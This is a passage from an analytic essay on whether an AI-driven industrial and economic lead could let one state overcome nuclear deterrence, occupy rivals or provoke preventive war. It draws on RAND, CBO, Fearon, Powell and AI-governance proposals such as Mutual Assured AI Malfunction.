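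Minerals look like a smaller problem. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that after several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, which would hardly reduce overall growth. Oil is a bigger problem, because quadrupling the economy with present methods would use up most of the reserves. Binder thinks switching to solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Advanced chips could be another bottleneck. Some readers of Part 1 argued that chipmaking is so complex and slow to expand that extra spending might not remove the bottleneck. Binder was sceptical, but he had not studied chips in detail and accepted that his broad industry categories might hide such a bottleneck.

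All of this assumes that robots can do the work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which AI automates cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The 80-year gap follows from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing and that computing power grows by 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would be 23 years. Binder expects almost no gap, because an AI able to do every remote job could also control a machine, and people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades. Recent progress in robotics makes an 80-year gap hard to believe, but even a five-year gap would give followers time to catch up in AI before the industrial explosion began.

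### When one country leads in AI and another in manufacturing

The United States has the best AI models and the most computing power, while China has more of the industry that would build the robots.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world commercial shipbuilding, 2024 | about 0.1% | over 50% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | about 34,000 | about 295,000 |
| Drones a year, 2025 | about 50,000 (Army purchases) | over 8 million (possible production) |
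| Value added in manufacturing, 2024 | about $2.9 trillion | about $4.7 trillion |

The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, and the drone figures come from US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll, who told Reuters in November 2025 that the Army wanted to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. The drone figures compare purchases with capacity, so they exaggerate the gap. *From Slogan to Standard* (Benitez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since asked for $54 billion to expand autonomous drone warfare.

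How much these gaps matter depends on industry's doubling time, *D*. By the earlier formula for a clock-time lead, a country whose industry starts out *r* times smaller needs a head start of *D* log₂ *r* to catch up. If industry doubled once a year, the United States would need a head start of about eight months to offset China's lead in manufacturing as a whole, and about three years to offset its lead in installing robots. American AI leads of four to seven months would not be enough for either. If industry doubled every three months, the required head starts would fall to about two months and nine months, and an AI lead might be enough to offset the overall manufacturing gap.

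China would benefit most if AI spread faster than factories. It could run a copied model within days, while the United States would need at least several years to copy a Chinese shipyard. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. Such states might find it easier to override local objections and hold down consumption while they built factories.

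The United States would benefit most if China lacked the chips to run millions of AI workers. The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1 estimates that a single server could replace more than a hundred workers. If so, a shortage of chips would hardly hold China back. But the estimate rests on a guess about the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The United States could also share its AI with Japan and South Korea, which build most of the ships made outside China.

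Many weapons need little computing power. Gupta and Reddie (2026) note in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. A country with modest AI and huge drone factories may therefore be better armed than a country with advanced AI and small drone factories, at least until the second country uses its AI to build better factories.

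### Quantity against quality

Burdette and colleagues (2026) conclude in a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, that AI could favour quantity over quality, because it makes cheap uncrewed weapons more capable. A drone doesn't need a cockpit or a trained pilot, and its owner can afford to lose it. War on the Rocks gives the example of the Houthis in Yemen, whose cheap Iranian-designed drones have cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars. A leading country that is short of factories may therefore not be able to win with a few superior weapons.

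RAND's argument uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. If every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength is

$$S = q\,n^2,$$

where *n* is the number of units and *q* is how deadly each one is. Numbers count twice because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes RAND's example of the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War that was about nine times as deadly as the American P-51. Three times as many P-51s would have been enough to match it.

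The same source compares 300 superb fighters, each nine times as deadly as its opponents, with 950 cheap ones. The superb force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap one has 950², or about 900,000. The cheap force wins with about 300 aircraft left. RAND estimates that China's J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that ratio, the 950 cheap fighters would cost about as much as 200 superb ones, so the winning side would also have spent less.

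This result depends heavily on the square law. If the aircraft fought a series of single combats instead, strength would be *q* × *n*, and matching the 300 superb fighters would take 2,700 cheap ones, which would cost nearly twice as much. Real battles fall in between, since aircraft with better sensors and longer range can often choose when to fight and how many opponents to face. RAND's claim is also weaker than ScienceBlog's account of it. The key findings, which Homeland Security Newswire reprinted under the report's title, are that quantity could gain an advantage "for some applications" and that the most advanced weapons will still have important roles.

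Under the square law, if a rival has ten times as many weapons as the leader, each of the leader's weapons has to be a hundred times as deadly to match it. RAND treats the Me 262's advantage as roughly the best anyone could expect against a capable opponent, though that judgement is based on past wars, and a much larger lead in AI might produce a greater advantage. The leader could also use its AI to design weapons that are cheap to make in large numbers, which would help it more than making each one slightly better. Otherwise, it would need a way to win without wearing down the enemy's forces, such as disabling the enemy's communications or destroying its most important weapons before it can use them.

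## Could military superiority overcome nuclear deterrence and resistance?

A leading state would most need to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. The United States protects this capability by keeping missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and it also has bombers. Russia and China also have missiles on large trucks that can move and hide. Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker that misses even a small part of such a force may lose several cities, whatever happens in the rest of the war.

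Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. In their example, the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do it.

### Why a poor state can deter a rich one

Deterrence depends on how much damage the weaker side can still do, which has little to do with its share of world output. Suppose a follower has 300 nuclear weapons, and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each of them, independently of the others. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Three warheads would do the leader no less harm if it were a hundred times richer than the follower, and they might do more, since its cities would contain more wealth.

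Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed AI and deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with a podcast. Winter-Levy argues that in a dispute between nuclear powers, the side that cares more about the outcome and will take greater risks tends to get its way, even if it is weaker. He too cites North Korea, which resists the United States and South Korea although their combined economic output is about a thousand times its own.

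North Korea is an imperfect example of nuclear deterrence because it had already resisted American pressure for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, helped by Chinese support and by artillery within range of Seoul. But it does show that a country can have a thousandfold economic lead over another for years without controlling it.

Some strategists think an attacker doesn't need to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons. As Winter-Levy explains, academics mostly hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also think opponents will take American threats more seriously if they know the United States could limit the damage.

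Damage limitation could help a leader win a particular confrontation, but world domination would require much more, because nine states have nuclear weapons today. If a leader had an independent 90% chance of completely disarming each of the other eight, it would have only a 43% chance of disarming them all. In practice, some of the eight might be its allies, and others might surrender or put their forces on higher alert after seeing what happened to the first.

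### Finding hidden forces

Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways to defeat a second-strike capability: destroying all the weapons, stopping the order to fire them, and intercepting them in flight.

Long before recent AI, some analysts thought nuclear weapons were getting easier to destroy. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that new technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Lieber attributes this to much more accurate weapons, which threaten hardened silos, and to better remote sensing, which threatens hidden forces. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for applying their argument to American missile submarines. This matters because the argument has to hold for the weapons that are hardest to find.

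In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that a country with superintelligence could locate even the quietest submarines with better sensors and analysis, and could use huge numbers of tiny drones to find and sabotage nuclear forces on land. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more detailed case that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He argues that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading country could then afford dense networks of satellites to search the land and oceans, and underwater drones to follow what they found.

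Cheaper satellites would not necessarily make submarines easier to find. Winter-Levy notes that seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, that submarines are very quiet compared with the surrounding ocean, and that they have sometimes collided because neither detected the other. One submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so finding most of an enemy's submarines isn't enough. He cites a study in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least the next twenty years.

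AI looks more useful against missile trucks. American intelligence agencies probably collect more images and signals than their analysts can examine, and software could use them to greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search. The trucks' owners could respond with decoys, netting over roads and more frequent movement. These measures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the leader's. The leader's AI might learn to identify a particular decoy, but the leader would have to be sure that it had identified all of them.

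The United States gained an advantage at sea during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, it was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says the United States never came close to being able to destroy them all at once. So a follower can adapt slowly for many years and still keep its deterrent.

Both he and Lalwani stress that nobody can realistically test a disarming attack. Some parts are easier to test than others, since a navy could practise on its own submarines or check its predictions against the dates when foreign ones return to port. But it can't rehearse destroying every weapon simultaneously, and an attack in which each part works 99% of the time may still fail as a whole. A president would have to rely on an AI system's assessment of an operation that nobody had carried out, knowing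 that an error could kill millions of people.

A very fast takeoff would help the attacker most. Winter-Levy says what matters is how quickly AI progress produces a military advantage compared with how quickly threatened states adapt. He adds that rivals would see a leader filling the oceans with sensors, but might not notice if the leader became much better at analysing information it already had. This less visible progress gives rivals less time to respond, but it also relies more on analysis that the leader can't fully check.

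### Disrupting command

A leading state might instead try to stop its enemy's leaders from detecting an attack or sending orders. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to help with this, and the hardest to assess from outside. Nuclear command networks probably have weaknesses, but they are among the best-protected networks a state owns. States duplicate them, run them on different software, and keep digital technology out of some parts. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground.

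An attack of this kind is especially hard to test. If the attacker tries its software on the real network, it risks discovery, and the defender could see the intrusion as the start of a nuclear war. The attacker therefore has to practise on a model built from whatever it knows about a very secret system.

Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leaders could no longer order it. Winter-Levy thinks disruption might at most delay a response while the attacker went after the weapons.

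A follower can make this route harder by letting junior officers launch nuclear weapons, or by relying more on automation. Both preserve deterrence but make accidents more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states to be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident that their forces would survive an attack. A leader that seemed close to being able to disarm its rivals would therefore increase the risk of an unintended nuclear war, in which it could lose its own cities.

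### What wealth could buy in missile defence

Missile defence is the route on which a purely economic lead should help most, because the leader can buy more interceptors. Suppose *N* warheads are approaching, the defender fires *k* interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a probability *p* of destroying its target. If every shot is independent of the others, the expected number of warheads that get through is

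$$L = N(1-p)^k,$$

and the chance that none does is

$$P_0 = \left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^N.$$

The table shows the results for 400 warheads and interceptors that work 90% of the time.

| Shots at each warhead | Interceptors fired | Expected leaks | Chance of no leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 | almost none |
| 2 | 800 | 4 | 2% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 0.04 | 96% |

The last 400 interceptors turn a reckless gamble into a likely success. A country with a hundred times its rival's output could easily pay for them and many more. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. On these assumptions, wealth would overcome deterrence, at least against a force of this size.

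Decoys would make defense much harder. If each warhead travelled with ten identical-looking decoys, the defender would face 4,400 objects and would need 17,600 interceptors to fire four times at each. A defender with only 1,600 interceptors could fire once at about a third of the objects, and some 270 warheads would get through. Better AI might distinguish the warheads from the decoys, but Winter-Levy points out that it would need reliable data about both, which rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify.

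The assumption that interceptors fail independently is even weaker. Interceptors of the same type share software, sensors and design faults, as the US Navy's torpedoes did in 1942. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common fault lowers every interceptor's success rate from 90% to 50%. With the fault, four shots at each warhead would let 25 warheads through. Allowing for that 5% chance raises the expected number of leaks from 0.04 to about 1.3. A fifth shot would still let 12 or 13 through if the fault were present, so buying more of the same interceptor helps much less than the table suggests. A rich leader could buy several unrelated systems instead, but it would never have tested them together against a real attack.

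The follower can also avoid the interceptors. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and Winter-Levy mentions that a follower could smuggle a weapon into the country in advance. The leader could guard its ports and borders as well, but it would have to defend against every means of delivery, because the follower needs only one to work.

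### What the official estimates imply

The United States is trying to build a national missile defence called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching President Trump's 2025 order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years in 2026 dollars, with interceptors in space accounting for 60% of the total. CBO's report, quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, assumes 7,800 of these interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles at once. Most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment, and each would last about five years. CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with their existing forces.

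The Pentagon's figure is much lower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects it to cost about $185 billion through 2035, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. The two figures describe different systems. David Mosher of CBO told senators in September 2026 that his office had not estimated the cost of the Pentagon's design, MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports. That design has more modest aims, at least initially. Its first stage, due by 2028, should protect against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation", according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Todd Harrison, an outside analyst, reached a figure close to CBO's. He estimates that $1 trillion would buy enough space interceptors to stop five missiles soon after launch, 50 hypersonic weapons and 50 warheads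 in mid-flight, along with other defences (Defense One, 2026).

CBO puts the cost of the space layer at $743 billion over 20 years, or about $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once. As a rough estimate, scaling it up to stop 400 missiles would cost about $30 trillion, or roughly 5% of present American output a year for 20 years. An economy ten times as large could pay for it with 0.5% of its output.

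The follower could respond by building more missiles, so it also matters how much stopping a missile costs compared with building one. If both sides spend the same share of output, a leader with *R* times the follower's output can keep up as long as stopping a missile costs less than *R* times as much as building one. If a missile costs $100 million, the leader would need to be over 700 times as rich as the follower at CBO's prices. If AI made the leader's interceptors ten times cheaper, as Pimpale expects, the leader would need to be about 74 times as rich, so a hundredfold economic lead would be enough.

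Pimpale's estimate of a tenfold saving may be optimistic. He bases it partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI eliminated only those costs, total costs would fall just two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to cut production costs by a factor of three to five. Pimpale thinks it could, because many expensive components contain cheap parts and a lot of engineering time.

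That price is for stopping the missiles CBO had in mind. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, argue that Russia and China could easily adopt effective countermeasures to interceptors in space. A sufficiently rich leader would still have a good chance of blocking a small or outdated arsenal. Against a large and varied one, more spending would probably reduce the damage a great deal, but the leader couldn't be very confident of escaping it unless it was also far ahead in technology.

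### Growing without attacking

A leader might not have to defeat nuclear deterrence if it could outgrow its nuclear-armed rivals. Nuclear threats are believable when a state's survival or territory is at stake, but much less so as a response to a rival building factories, buying up minerals or putting solar panels in orbit. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "salami tactics" for taking what one wants in steps too small to be worth a war. A leader could grow from 30% of world output to 99% without doing anything that would justify nuclear retaliation.

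The leader would then control nearly all of the world's wealth, but not the people living under the follower's nuclear protection. Whether that counts as a decisive strategic advantage depends on how literally we take "complete world domination".

Further growth could also weaken the follower's deterrent. The leader could spread its industry over many sites, build shelters for its population, and replace its defences every few years while the follower's missiles aged. A threat to destroy ten cities would deter a country less if it could protect most of their inhabitants and rebuild quickly. But democratic governments have acted to avoid far smaller losses, and a leader growing this fast could get most of what it wanted by waiting.

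The follower would anticipate this. It would have the most bargaining power early on, while its weapons still worked and the leader's defences were incomplete. It would also be most tempted to attack or sabotage the leader during that period.

### Governing a defeated country

A leader that disarmed its rival would still have to make the rival's population obey. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), RAND analyst James Quinlivan examined how many soldiers and police this takes. A peaceful society such as the United States manages with two or three police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. Britain and its local partners used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 in Malaya in the 1950s and later in Northern Ireland, and this ratio became a common rule of thumb for restoring order in a hostile country.

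For a population of 1.4 billion, about the size of China's or India's, the rule gives 28 million troops, roughly as many people as serve in all the world's armed and paramilitary forces combined. If troops spent only a third of their time abroad, the leader would need 84 million, about a quarter of the US population.

The American-led coalition in Iraq had about 180,000 troops at its peak, or six to seven per 1,000 Iraqis. Violence fell sharply after 2007, when Iraqi forces were growing and tens of thousands of Sunni fighters changed sides. In Afghanistan, foreign forces peaked at about 4 per 1,000. Afghan soldiers and police brought the total to about 16 on paper, close to Quinlivan's figure, but many of them stopped fighting in 2021 once the Americans were leaving.

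The ratio shouldn't be treated as a law, since the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found no support for a fixed threshold when he studied 171 campaigns against insurgents in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011). In late 1945 about 430,000 American troops occupied Japan, or 6 per 1,000 inhabitants, and they met almost no armed resistance. The Japanese government had surrendered, and its officials and police kept working under American orders. An occupier therefore needs far fewer people when the defeated state cooperates. It may fail even with many more when its local partners don't believe in the cause.

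Automation could change these numbers a lot. Davidson and Hadshar give the example of a robot that costs $100,000. At that price, 28 million would cost $2.8 trillion, about a tenth of one year's American output. At the rate of production Denain and Rivière thought plausible by the end of 2030, building them would take about three to six years. A much richer country could build them faster. The robots would not need to go home, and they would not fear injury or sympathise with the people they guarded. AI could also watch cameras, listen to calls in every language and follow each person's movements, which no occupying army has been able to do.

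Surveillance alone is not enough to control a population. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers, together about 17 for every 1,000 of the country's 16 million people. The government still fell that autumn, because the crowds had grown too large, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks and East German leaders were unwilling to order a massacre. A ruthless foreign government might be willing to give that order, and its machines might carry it out. If so, automation would remove the limit set by people's reluctance to kill as well as the limit set by the number of people available.

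An automated occupier would also depend less on the people it ruled. Strikes and go-slows have worked against occupiers who needed local workers to run railways and mines, but they would achieve little against a country whose robots could do the work. Resisters could still cut power lines, disable cameras, hide among the population and learn how the machines behaved. But if the leader's industry was large enough, it could replace broken machines indefinitely, so sabotage might make the occupation expensive without ending it.

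A leader might avoid occupation by leaving local rulers in place and threatening to kill them if they disobeyed. This would take far fewer resources than policing a billion people, and AI would make the threat more precise. But the war with Iran suggests that such threats can fail, since the leaders who survived the strikes still refused to give up their uranium.

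## Would rivals let one actor pull ahead?

A follower that expects to lose its bargaining power has a reason to use it while it can. But war is wasteful even for the winner. James Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that if two states agree about who would probably win, they could divide what they are disputing roughly as they expect a war would, and avoid the losses of fighting. A theory of war therefore has to explain why states sometimes fail to make this bargain.

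One of Fearon's explanations for war is that a rising state can't reliably promise to leave its rival alone. Once it is stronger it will be able to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to the promise. The declining state may then start a preventive war, even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Control of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq a lot of leverage over the American economy, even though Iraq was never going to invade the United States.

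### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a rival are disputing something worth 1 a year. Both value next year's prize at 0.9 times this year's (the discount factor), so holding it forever is worth 10. The rival has a 50% chance of winning a war today and would lose 1 from the fighting either way. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the rival.

Next year the rival's chance of winning a war will be only 5%. To avoid war now, the leader could hand over this year's entire prize, worth 1. But from next year the leader could take 95% of the stream by force, so it would not settle for less. That leaves the rival at most 5% of the stream's value of 10, which is 0.5 next year, or 0.45 today. Waiting therefore gives the rival at most 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

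| Rival's chance next year | Cost of war to the rival | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Does it fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4 | 1.45 | Yes |
| 45% | 1 | 4 | 5.05 | Not if the leader offers enough |
| 5% | 6 | −1 | 1.45 | No |

In the last row, war does 6 units of damage to the rival because the leader can retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the rival would do better to give up everything than to fight. All three rows assume that war does no damage to the leader. If it did 1 unit of damage to the leader as well, waiting would be worth up to 2.35 in the first row, and the rival would still fight.

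Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition for war in such cases:

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)].$$

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are what the rising and declining states can each get by fighting, *B* is the value of everything they could divide, and *δ* is the discount factor. The left side measures how much the rising state's position improves in one period. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the first row, the left side is 0.9 × 9.5 − 5 = 3.55 and the right side is 10 − (5 + 4) = 1, so the states fight.

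The speed of the change matters as much as its size. With these numbers, the rival fights only if its chance of winning will drop below a third within a year. If its chance fell from 50% to 5% in nine yearly steps of five points, it would end up just as weak but would never have to fight to get a fair deal. A leader that pulls ahead slowly may therefore meet less resistance than one that does so suddenly, even though its rivals have longer to respond.

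The example also leaves out growth. Suppose AI will make the prize ten times larger from next year, but a preventive attack would destroy the leader's data centres and keep the prize at its present size. Fighting is still worth 4, but waiting could now be worth up to 5.5, because 5% of the larger prize equals half of the present one. A rival that cared only about wealth would wait, but one that cared about its independence might still fight, since its share would depend on an overwhelmingly powerful neighbour.

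### How often states fight preventive wars

Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The best-known case is Germany's fear of Russian growth before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not use its future strength against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. But Fearon doubts that Germany's fear caused the First World War by itself. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war with Russia, though they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

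States have also let dangerous shifts happen. In 1963 President Kennedy's government discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities and asked whether the Soviet Union might help, but Soviet leaders showed no interest. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test. A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of attacking. This fits Powell's condition, since the expected shift was small compared with the losses a war would bring.

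*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war have been extremely rare. History therefore contains few tests of what states would do if one country's output started doubling every year, so the rarity of preventive wars over economic growth is weak evidence that growth that fast would be safe.

Powell describes another way a lead could cause war, even without a sudden shift. A state may decide that keeping enough forces to deter an opponent forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A follower that had to keep building missiles to overcome a much richer leader's defences could eventually reach that conclusion.

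Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would invite attack unless rivals did not understand its importance, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. They think a project that large is unlikely to stay secret. A nuclear-armed leader could retaliate, but Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. The rival could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. In the worked example, the rival fights if its losses from war would be below 3.55, so an attack that seems containable is much more tempting than one that would probably end in a full nuclear exchange.

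### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states should use the threat of such attacks to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance could start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

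Supporters say this kind of deterrence will exist whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop weapons that undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Those rivals would have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage before that happened. The commitment problem applies here too, though sabotage is an easier form of attack.

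The threat works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and be used to estimate its power use, but they can't show which algorithms it runs. A company could also keep its best model for internal use. A rival might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was far from a breakthrough.

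Better information would not always prevent war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that more common knowledge about AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, but could also alarm a state that had underestimated its rival. In Powell's historical example, Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions to him, but became readier to fight as it learned more.

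Another objection concerns when sabotage should begin. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. This problem is worse for an economic lead than for a secret weapons project. Katzke and Futerman think states could easily distinguish a project to build superintelligence from civilian AI, which would help them verify an agreement. But if the threat is a whole economy growing at 30% a year, the civilian activity is itself the danger, and the leader would cross no obvious line in any particular month.

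MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop progress for long. If the leader's computing capacity doubles every *D* years and an attack destroys a share *f* of it, the attack sets the leader back by roughly

$$D \log_2 \frac{1}{1-f}$$

years. With capacity doubling every year, destroying 10% of it gains about eight weeks, and destroying half gains a year. If capacity doubled every three months, destroying half would gain only three months. A leader can limit its losses by spreading its computers over many sites and keeping copies of its trained models elsewhere. The attacker would also have to expect retaliation against its own data centres.

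Outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet, a covert attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 machines at the site, yet Iran's production of enriched uranium was soon rising again. Attacks on chip factories could cause longer delays, because these factories are much scarcer than data centres and take years to replace, but such attacks would also be much harder to pass off as accidents.

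The objections make sabotage look like an unreliable way to stop a determined leader, and MIRI also expects it to be unstable. But they don't show that a frightened rival wouldn't try it. A state with no better option might accept a plan that gained it only a year.

### Embargoes and theft

Rivals could also slow the leader by refusing to sell it something it needs. China supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, magnets and weapons. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that after the September 2026 summit the United States and China were still discussing American complaints about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals. A richer leader could open its own mines and refineries, so an embargo would work best if rivals imposed it early.

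An embargo can also cause the war it was meant to prevent. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which had been buying about 80% of its supply from the US. Japan had enough in storage for two years at most. Its leaders knew that their navy would get weaker every month, and they attacked in December. An AI leader that lost access to chips or minerals might similarly decide to seize them while it still could.

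Technology theft makes preventive war less likely by reducing the shift in power. In the worked example, a rival that could steal enough to keep its chance of winning at 40% would have no need to fight. A leader that prevented all theft would keep a larger lead but would give its rivals more reason to attack.

### Whether coalitions form in time

States have traditionally allied against a rival that is getting too strong. European states formed coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany, and none of the three ended up ruling the continent. This record suggests that a leader would face united opposition, but the coalitions often formed slowly. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia did not all fight Napoleon at the same time until 1813, after he had beaten most of them separately and lost an army in Russia. France and Russia completed their alliance against Germany in 1894, more than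 twenty years after German unification.

Outside modern Europe, balancing has a worse record. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight international systems covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. Qin's conquest of the other Chinese states is perhaps the most relevant case, because it ended with one state ruling the whole system. Qin used bribes and separate deals to keep its rivals from uniting. Qi stayed out while Qin conquered the others, then surrendered in 221 BC.

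Each member of a coalition has a reason to leave the effort to the others. A leader with advanced AI could strengthen that reason by offering medicines, cheap goods or access to its models to any state that stayed neutral. The first states to accept might get the best terms.

Few states tried to balance against the United States after 1991, although it was far stronger than anyone else. Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that it was so far ahead in economic, military and technological power at once that matching it would have required several major powers to cooperate closely. He also argued that if a challenger such as China or Russia armed itself against the United States, its neighbours would feel threatened first and seek American help.

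This account implies that other countries become less likely to balance against a leader once it passes some threshold, so a country that passed it before the others organised might never face an alliance.

But there are other explanations for why the other major powers didn't ally against the United States after 1991. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats rather than against power alone, and the United States was far away and had no plans to conquer the other major powers. Jack Levy and William Thompson found in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) that European powers often allied against the strongest land power but generally not against the leading sea power, which was usually a rich trading state. An AI leader that mainly traded and invested might also meet little opposition, at least until its economy had grown enormously.

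Russia and China did not need an alliance to survive American predominance, because each could deter an invasion with its own nuclear weapons. If a leader in AI seemed likely to undermine those deterrents, the calm of the 1990s would be a poor guide to how rivals would react. That calm also didn't last. China has built the world's largest navy by number of ships and cooperates closely with Russia, though this response took more than two decades.

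Governments can act much faster when they have already agreed on whom to oppose. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. But they were already allies, and the invasion was a clear signal. An AI lead that became decisive within a year might not provide one.

Some people would rather build the coalition in advance. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that several states jointly deter a bid for dominance through an international organisation that controls computing power. The organisation would at first make decisions somewhat like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and German heavy industry under a common authority so that neither country could secretly arm against the other. France proposed that community in May 1950, and it began work in August 1952.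 That was quick for such an ambitious institution, but it took several times longer than recent AI leads have lasted.

### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

A rising state that wants to avoid a preventive war can give away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets "compensation" in classical European diplomacy this way. When a state gained territory, other powers expected it to let them gain some too. An AI leader could share its models, sell chips to its rivals or let them host some of its data centres. Such transfers are more convincing than promises because the leader can't easily take them back, but they also reduce the lead it was presumably seeking.

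Promises to share the benefits later are much weaker. The LessWrong essay argues that a share of the wealth from superintelligence would be very attractive compared with risking nuclear war, if the leader could guarantee it. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore any treaty it had signed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates.

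The LessWrong essay suggests two ways AI could help. Much better lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, and an AI system that refused to help its country disempower others would limit what the country could do. Neither would be enough alone. A sincere leader can change their mind or lose office, and the state that trained an AI system could retrain it. Rivals would need continuing access to the system and its computers to check for retraining, which a country worried about espionage would be reluctant to allow.

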